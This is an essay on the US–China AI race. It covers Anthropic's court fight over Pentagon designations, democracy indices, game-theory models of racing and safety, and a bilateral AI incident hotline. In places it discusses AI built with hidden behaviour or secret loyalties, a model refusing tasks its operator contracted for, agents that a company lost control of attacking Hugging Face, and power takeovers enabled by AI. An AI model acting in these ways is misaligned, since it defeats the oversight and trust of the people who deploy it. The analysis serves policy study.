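| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily stops the government from enforcing its ban on Claude |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the Pentagon's other designation |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Rules the first designation unlawful |
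| September 25 | Washington | Upholds the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) adds that Lin doubted the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage because the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation.

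Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority of the federal court in Washington that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The fear has some basis. A commander needs to know that a system won't stop working during an operation because its maker disapproves. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that a company could build hidden behaviour into military AI. But they want military AI to refuse illegal orders, and a government could describe that safeguard as sabotage by the supplier. Publishing the rules for when a system will refuse, and letting outsiders test them, would help distinguish the safeguard from sabotage.

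Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon's leader "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

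Supporters of an American lead can find encouragement here. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government, won in one court and stayed in business. Those who filed briefs on its side in Washington included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and employees of its competitors. Alibaba would be very unlikely to sue the Chinese army over limits on surveillance.

The courts were slow, however. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on September 2, three weeks before the Washington court ruled. That court had declined in April to step in before ruling, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and the country was in an active military conflict. Anthropic's win in San Francisco didn't free it from the Pentagon's ban, because the other designation remained in force.

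Both lawsuits were about how the government could treat a supplier. They left open whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can look for a company with fewer objections. Anthropic, a private company, chose its own restrictions and could drop them. Many people who dislike mass surveillance still don't want a company's chief executive to decide how an elected government fights. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law, which would bind every supplier and every later president.

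### Measuring the gap between the two countries

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates democracy in 179 countries. Typically five or more experts on a country score each of dozens of features, such as press censorship or how freely the legislature investigates the government. A statistical model combines their scores into indices from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, the freedoms they need, civil liberties, and the checks on a country's leaders.

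Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give the following scores for the end of 2025.

| Index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Electoral democracy | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Civil liberties and checks on leaders | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Equal rights and access to power | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Citizens' participation | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Quality of public debate | 0.61 | 0.23 |

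The gap of 0.53 on the main index is far larger than any reasonable allowance for error. V-Dem's range of uncertainty for the United States runs from 0.51 to 0.62. On this evidence, the two systems are not equivalent.

But the American score was 0.75 a year earlier. Three more falls of that size would bring it down to China's level. V-Dem has more than 25,000 yearly scores going back to 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

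The decline was steepest in the checks that matter most for controlling a leader with powerful AI. The index of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over 100 years. Nord and colleagues conclude that Congress is now unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the government. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, mostly on minor matters. The score for courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. But when the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new one under a different law.

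Expert ratings are opinions, and experts may share a political mood. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise parts of its annual report for inflated language and too little attention to uncertainty. But they stand by the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, which use their own methods, also recorded notable American declines in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

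All these indices describe how a country governs its own people. They are weaker evidence about how it would treat foreigners, and they don't measure who controls its AI companies.

### Can the next election repair the damage?

A supporter of an American lead can accept all this and reply that Americans can still vote their leaders out, while Chinese citizens can't. Good evidence supports this reply. Nord and colleagues find that about 70% of episodes of democratic decline since the current wave began have later reversed, often because of an election. In 2023, Poland's voters replaced a government that had weakened the courts and media, and Brazil's voters did something similar in 2022.

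The United States has partly recovered once already. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, then rose to 0.79 by 2023.

Recovery is often incomplete elsewhere too. Democracy in Poland is still below its 2015 level. Zambia's voters removed an increasingly autocratic president in 2021, but the new government has also undermined rights and institutions. The 70% figure also depends on the dates chosen for the start and end of a decline, which V-Dem's principal investigators consider partly arbitrary.

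One-party states can change too. Taiwan was one until the late 1980s, and its score of 0.70 is now higher than America's. Nord and colleagues find that when autocracies start to democratise, about 70% succeed. But voters in a democracy can begin change at a scheduled election, whereas in China the Party would have to allow it or lose control.

American elections still worked in 2024, when V-Dem's experts last rated them, so the United States kept a fairly high electoral score in 2025. The experts will next rate the November 2026 midterms, and Nord and colleagues saw warning signs ahead of that vote. The Justice Department had sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter lists, and 40% of the country's election officials had left since 2020. But the states run elections, and federal courts have blocked much of Trump's order to change the rules.

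The more serious problem with relying on the next election is that it may come too late. Americans will not choose another president until November 2028, the year in which Anthropic sets its two scenarios. If decisive AI arrives before then, whoever holds office will control the government's use of it before voters have a say. The record of recoveries also comes from a world in which every leader needed human staff, so it is weak evidence about a leader who could replace them with AI.

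Elections therefore strengthen the argument for an American lead much more if AI takes ten years to become decisive than if it takes two. People who argue for hurrying usually assume the shorter time.

In the first case of the earlier calculation, a democratic lead was worth 0.48 more than an authoritarian one. If there is a one in four chance that the democracy's leaders use AI to stay in power permanently, and the result is as bad as an authoritarian lead, that advantage shrinks by a quarter, to 0.36. It would disappear only if such a takeover were certain, so the danger at home weakens the case for a democratic lead without reversing it. The danger also means that safeguards against a takeover at home could be worth more than another small advance.

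### Who holds the strongest system

Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, but laws, competitors and employees can restrain them. Employees may have more power than they realise. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff overruled the board that was supposed to supervise him, which shows that their support matters but not that they will use their power to demand caution. They will lose that power if AI takes over their research.

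A company doesn't have an army, though, and the government can stop it from selling a model, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5 in June. A company that wanted to seize power would probably need to build secret loyalties into AI systems that other institutions use. Audits are therefore especially important when a company is in the lead.

A government project would have clearer legal limits, and elected officials would be responsible for it. But it would give the strongest AI to the same people who control the army, police and intelligence agencies. Secrecy would make it harder for journalists and most legislators to see what the project was doing. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, could help, but Trump fired the ones at 17 or more agencies in 2025. Over 300,000 federal employees were also laid off or left voluntarily that year.

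Davidson and his co-authors advise against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It might be necessary, since a single project would end the race among American companies. Anyone who proposes one for the sake of safety should also explain who could stop the president from misusing it.

Keeping companies and government separate lets each restrain the other, since governments can regulate companies and companies can refuse to build what a government wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this arrangement is valuable but fragile. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, the next company may agree to such demands.

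In a coalition, no leader would have sole authority over the strongest system, so a takeover in one member country would be less likely to give someone control of it. The other members might also be better than the United States at protecting their democracy. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all vital to the chip supply, score between 0.70 and 0.77 on the Liberal Democracy Index, well above the United States.

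Shared ownership on paper would not be enough, because if most of the data centres were in America, an American president could take them over. The other members would need real control, such as a system that runs only when several governments approve, or computing power spread across their territory. They could also threaten to stop supplying chips and equipment, but chips already installed in American data centres would keep working.

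## How talk of a national race affects risk

American officials and executives often say that their country must beat China to powerful AI. People who think losing would be a catastrophe have a reason to accept more danger to win, and so do rivals who fear them. Researchers have studied this effect using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose.

### Enmity and safety

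Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A winner with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a useful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

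Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew their budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth es to the team, because it gets s instead of the (1 − e)s it would get from a rival's win. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams that is one case in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

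s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they take every precaution.

With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when enmity is 1, 33% when it is 0.75, and zero when it is 0.5.

In the first case of the earlier calculation, an authoritarian lead was worth 0.4 and a democratic one 1, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.6. Two teams that felt this way about each other would face a 17% chance of disaster. If each thought the other's win was worth 0.8, the chance would be zero. The earlier calculation held the chance of losing control fixed while the value of a Chinese lead changed, but in this model a worse opinion of the rival makes both winning more valuable and the race more dangerous. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away implies an enmity of about 1.

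Americans who believe a Chinese victory would be terrible will take more risks than those who don't, even if the belief is true.

The number of teams and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) matter as much as enmity (e). With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80% at e = 1, and from zero to 60% at e = 0.5. If μ is 2, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, even two bitter enemies take every precaution. Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. The model also assumes that safety precautions always slow development, although customers may prefer a reliable product. It is therefore better evidence that enmity adds to the danger than it is for any estimate of the size of the effect.

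### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk increases when teams know where they stand in the race, because they can then tell when cutting corners would help them. A team will gamble if it knows it is weak and hurry if it knows a rival is close behind.

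When everyone's capability is public, the level of safety the leader chooses, s, depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it doesn't try, its expected payoff from the leader's win is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The second team is better off not trying as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1.

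This supports the view that a large lead allows more caution. But the enmity that matters here is the second team's, because the leader is guarding against what that team might do. The paper gives every team the same enmity, so its results don't show this difference. If America leads, the safety of American AI depends partly on how much China fears an American victory, so Americans who want their country's developers to be careful have a reason not to increase that fear.

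In other models, a closer race is sometimes safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let countries wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is weak, that country holds off using the risky technology unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer. But if they are very hostile and the country behind is fairly close, it takes less care over safety for a chance of winning, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. The United States and China might be in this second situation, with a gap of seven or eight months and growing distrust, but nobody knows how close or how hostile two countries must be for it to apply.

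The same paper warns that safety research can partly undo its own benefits. If countries are avoiding the most dangerous versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer may tempt those countries to use them.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage greatly improves a country's chance of winning. A politician who describes AI as a sprint to a single finish line implies that the race is decisive. Anthropic's description of AI as a continuing contest should be less dangerous in this respect, even though Anthropic also wants America to win.

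Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that learning about a rival can raise or lower risk. Two countries may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are level and drop their precautions. On balance, they consider public information safer than private information except in highly decisive races.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do, partly to prepare for later inspections. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such openness raises the danger compared with nobody knowing anything. But the two countries already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the last two columns of the table are the fairer comparison. There, openness lowers the danger at moderate enmity and makes no difference when enmity is 1.

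### Fear and trust

Roussel and colleagues show that the same two countries can face either a prisoner's dilemma or a dilemma of trust, depending on what they think is at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, which defenders of racing often describe, each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. In a dilemma of trust, each would rather pause if it could be sure that the other would too.

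Their model gives two equally capable countries an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. At the paper's setting for well-informed rivals, a country that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, and any racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster −1. If a rival's safe win is worth nothing, the formula gives a country these average scores:

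| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28. If both paused, each would get 0.50.

Now suppose a rival's safe win is worth 0.3 instead, with everything else unchanged, because the loser shares some of the benefits or has less to fear from the winner.

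| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A country now does slightly better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, but it still races if it expects its rival to race.

A prisoner's dilemma and a dilemma of trust call for different diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by breaking a promise to pause, so an agreement needs penalties. In a dilemma of trust, neither country wants to break the promise as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so good evidence of what the other is doing, such as from inspections, might be enough. Talk that convinces both governments that losing would be unbearable can turn a dilemma of trust into a prisoner's dilemma, where inspections alone are not enough.

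Greater fear of disaster makes pausing more attractive. When a rival's win is worth nothing, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a dilemma of trust once a disaster would be about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Each country would then pause if it trusted the other to do the same. At about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also favors pausing, and at the paper's setting for greater uncertainty, this second threshold falls from about 8.9 to about 2.2. In this model, confident predictions that superintelligence is within reach therefore encourage racing unless they come with equally convincing warnings of disaster.

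When countries are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears a disaster and would probably win anyway, while the follower races because cutting corners is its best chance. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries paused or both raced, and a disaster would be twice as bad as a win is good. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 67%. It still prefers to pause, because racing too would raise the chance of a disaster from 5% to 15%.

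Critics of Amodei's plan to slow down fear that a follower would exploit a pause. The model partly supports them, since the follower does gain. But the leader also does better by its own standards, so the follower's gain is not enough to show that pausing is a mistake.

The model is highly simplified. Each country acts like a single person and chooses once between racing and pausing completely, and the race ends as soon as someone builds superintelligence. In reality, a president also has an election to think about, and a government can slow down a little and see what happens. Countries also act on how bad they believe a disaster would be, and those beliefs could be far from the truth.

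### Falling behind in an experiment

People often behave differently from the players in a mathematical model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and colleagues paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards but raised the player's own risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

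Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent did, and their first-round choices predicted their later ones. Their general attitude to risk mattered less than the state of the race.

If governments behave similarly, telling a country that it is losing could make it more reckless, even if its leaders are cautious. But the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned tests to turn up coincidences. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. And the experiment changed the players' position in the race, not how the race was described. To test the effect of race talk itself, researchers would have to give people the same facts with and without the language of a race and see whether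 their choices differed.

### Rival companies and rival countries

A company may be rushing mainly because of a domestic competitor. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for a commercial prize, with no foreign rival. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their combined expected profits, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 6%.

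The companies race because arriving early improves their chance of winning the prize, and because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the competition for the prize, averaging over two ways of calculating it.

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it requires audits but sets no limit on speed.

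The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario. The common rule is close to a halt, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A rule that could delay progress by at most 12 months would still leave the risk at 47%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

Even so, the model shows that companies could develop AI dangerously fast without any threat from China, so an executive who blames China for the pace may be leaving out much of the explanation. But more competitors don't always increase the risk. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a working paper in which a government-backed project designed for safety encourages private competitors to be more careful.

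A common rule for American companies could fail if a foreign rival ignored it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds to the model a second country that is six months behind, and assumes it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Catching up could take this long because the model implies that about 81% of the follower's progress would at first come from the leader's ideas, and the follower would have less to learn as it drew closer. The leader could then pause for longer than its six-month lead, but not indefinitely.

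Some domestic rules could even raise global risk. In Gan's example, a limit on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader safer but slows it most near the end of the race. The follower can then catch up just when the technology is most dangerous.

Both countries gain if they pause together, but each could gain more by cheating. The agreement holds only while catching cheats costs less than each country gains from cooperating. This becomes harder over time, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project could close the gap in 12 months at the beginning, but in less than six after two years. Gan estimates how long the agreement would last under several conditions:

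| Condition | How long both countries would keep to the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |

Trust can't replace monitoring in this model. Friendlier language might make an agreement easier to reach, but cheaper inspections would do more to keep it going. The figures in months depend on values Gan made up for illustration, including how much each country thinks winning is worth.

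### How companies and officials have cited China

American companies have used China in arguments about AI since at least 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and many similar episodes, drawing on a study its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

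The article and other accounts show people citing China for very different purposes:

| Date | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration | Controls on sales of advanced chips to China |
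| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Testing of AI for national security risks, and strict chip controls |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres, and looser copyright rules |
| September 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | Priority for beating China over regulating AI |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan and cited it in support of every proposal. Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 testimony, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

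The argument doesn't always work. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, but his stated objection was that it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, although opponents of regulation were still warning about China. There is much stronger evidence that people often use the argument than that it changes what governments do.

The race argument can also favour stricter rules. Chip controls are a demanding form of regulation, and they exist mainly because of concern about China. RAND describes AI as five separate races, including one to manage its risks, and suggests that a country that can handle AI accidents well could gain an advantage over one that can't. An official who wants to beat China could therefore support safety testing as well as chip controls.

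People who agree that there is a race can still disagree about how to win it. At an event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the best chips needed controls but wanted American technology to spread around the world, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports. Each position suited the speaker's company. The Biden and Trump administrations both spoke of a race, but Biden's concentrated on denying China chips and Trump's on exporting American technology.

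Politicians often take the rivalry for granted even when they are discussing regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined a series of congressional hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found a common assumption that American AI companies do necessary work by promoting the country's values and interests. Senator Chris Coons, for example, suggested that AI reinforced with American values could help stop the spread of the Chinese system. Lawmakers who believe that companies serve the nation by building AI may see rules that slow them down as unpatriotic.

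Amodei's position has changed. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo's 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, contrasts this warning with Amodei's later support for an American lead. Amodei could reply that the race has come anyway, and that his 2026 proposals for slowing down are meant to prevent such catastrophes.

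Critics of race talk have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded research groups that influenced the chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. Its article criticises both those groups and Anthropic, so bias in their favour is less of a worry.

### Beijing's response

American talk of a race may be making China more likely to join one, as Rendall and colleagues fear. Triolo calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. There is a little direct evidence of harm. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One person's remark doesn't prove much,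 but American words could plausibly affect Chinese policy in this way.

Chinese commentators also talk about who is winning. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI in September 2026 because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead. They cited the AI partnerships with 28 countries that China had announced in July.

In international meetings, China presents itself as a partner rather than a competitor. Since 2023 it has proposed several plans, including a Global AI Governance Initiative and help for developing countries. Wong, in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, sees these plans as a way to win influence while Washington stays wary of international bodies. Even if that is China's motive, the plans could still do some good, for instance by training officials in poorer countries.

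China is also starting to restrict its own technology. In July 2026 Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, while Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Quartz (2026). In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public.

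Rivalry may not be the only reason for the draft, although it looks like a response to American controls. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. A government might restrict the same models whether it was worried about terrorists or trying to stay ahead of America. The exemption for public technology suggests that Beijing still wants foreigners to build on Chinese open-weight models.

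### A hotline for AI incidents

Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to explore an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

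A powerful American model therefore brought the two governments closer to talking, at least for a while. A supporter of the entente strategy could say that China took part because America was ahead, but Washington was alarmed too, so the danger may have mattered more than the lead.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to hold their next talks on the risks and benefits of AI by November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two militaries are to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications.

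A hotline would be most useful when one government has to work out quickly whether it is under attack. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the attack for an American military operation. A call explaining that a company had lost control of its agents, and identifying the computers they were using, could prevent retaliation and help China stop the agents. The caller would not have to reveal how capable America's best models were, so the call should do little to encourage a race.

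Beijing would still have to answer the call and believe what it was told. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Neither government's announcement defines "incident", so a country could also keep quiet about an embarrassing accident without clearly breaking its word.

The choice of negotiators may limit the wider talks. Trade officials now coordinate AI issues for both countries, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The analysis lists these officials' frequent meetings as an advantage, but predicts that the talks will lean towards trade and export controls, where the two governments' interests conflict more than they do over accidents. Earlier talks had a related problem because the two sides' technical experts didn't match up, according to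 Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Bessent has described a narrower goal, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Both governments want this regardless of which is ahead, so they could cooperate on it without settling who should lead. Such a protocol would not reduce either country's reasons to race.

### If the rivalry is real

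Defenders of race talk can reply that they are describing a race that already exists. In 2017, before most American companies had begun to warn of a race, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its army would want powerful AI even if no American spoke of a race. If politicians stopped mentioning China, voters might also see less reason to pay for secure data centres or put up with limits on chip sales.

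The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States would enforce an international agreement on AI against its own companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China ignored it. It cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour under arms control treaties. It adds that China is behind in models and chips, so China benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

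Past cheating is a good reason not to rely on promises, but inspections are meant to solve that problem. Gan's model assumes that both countries would cheat if they could get away with it. NIPP's warning applies most strongly to an agreement that nobody can check, and less to one verified by counting chips in known data centres.

The reply also conflates several meanings of "race." China is competing with the United States in AI, but the claims that one side will win permanently, and that safety rules must wait until it does, go well beyond the evidence. In the models, these are the dangerous claims, because they raise enmity and make the contest look more decisive. An official could drop them and still argue for chip controls.

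Where countries have good reason to fear losing, talking about the race differently won't remove the fear, but making defeat less harmful might. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A credible promise that the loser would keep its independence and receive some of the benefits would have a similar effect. In the second payoff table, raising the value of a rival's win from 0 to 0.3 was enough to make a joint pause stable. Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China's government alone is a step toward such a promise, whereas Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" makes defeat look worse.

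There is still little evidence that race talk by itself changes how carefully anyone builds AI. The evidence consists mainly of models that assume the link, an experiment about falling behind, and a few accounts from people in the policy world. The Trump administration has talked about dominance more openly than its predecessor, but it still agreed to a hotline. Race talk evidently doesn't rule out cooperation on accidents, which doesn't require either country to slow down. An agreement to slow down would be a harder test, because both governments would have to risk losing a race they have told their citizens they must win.
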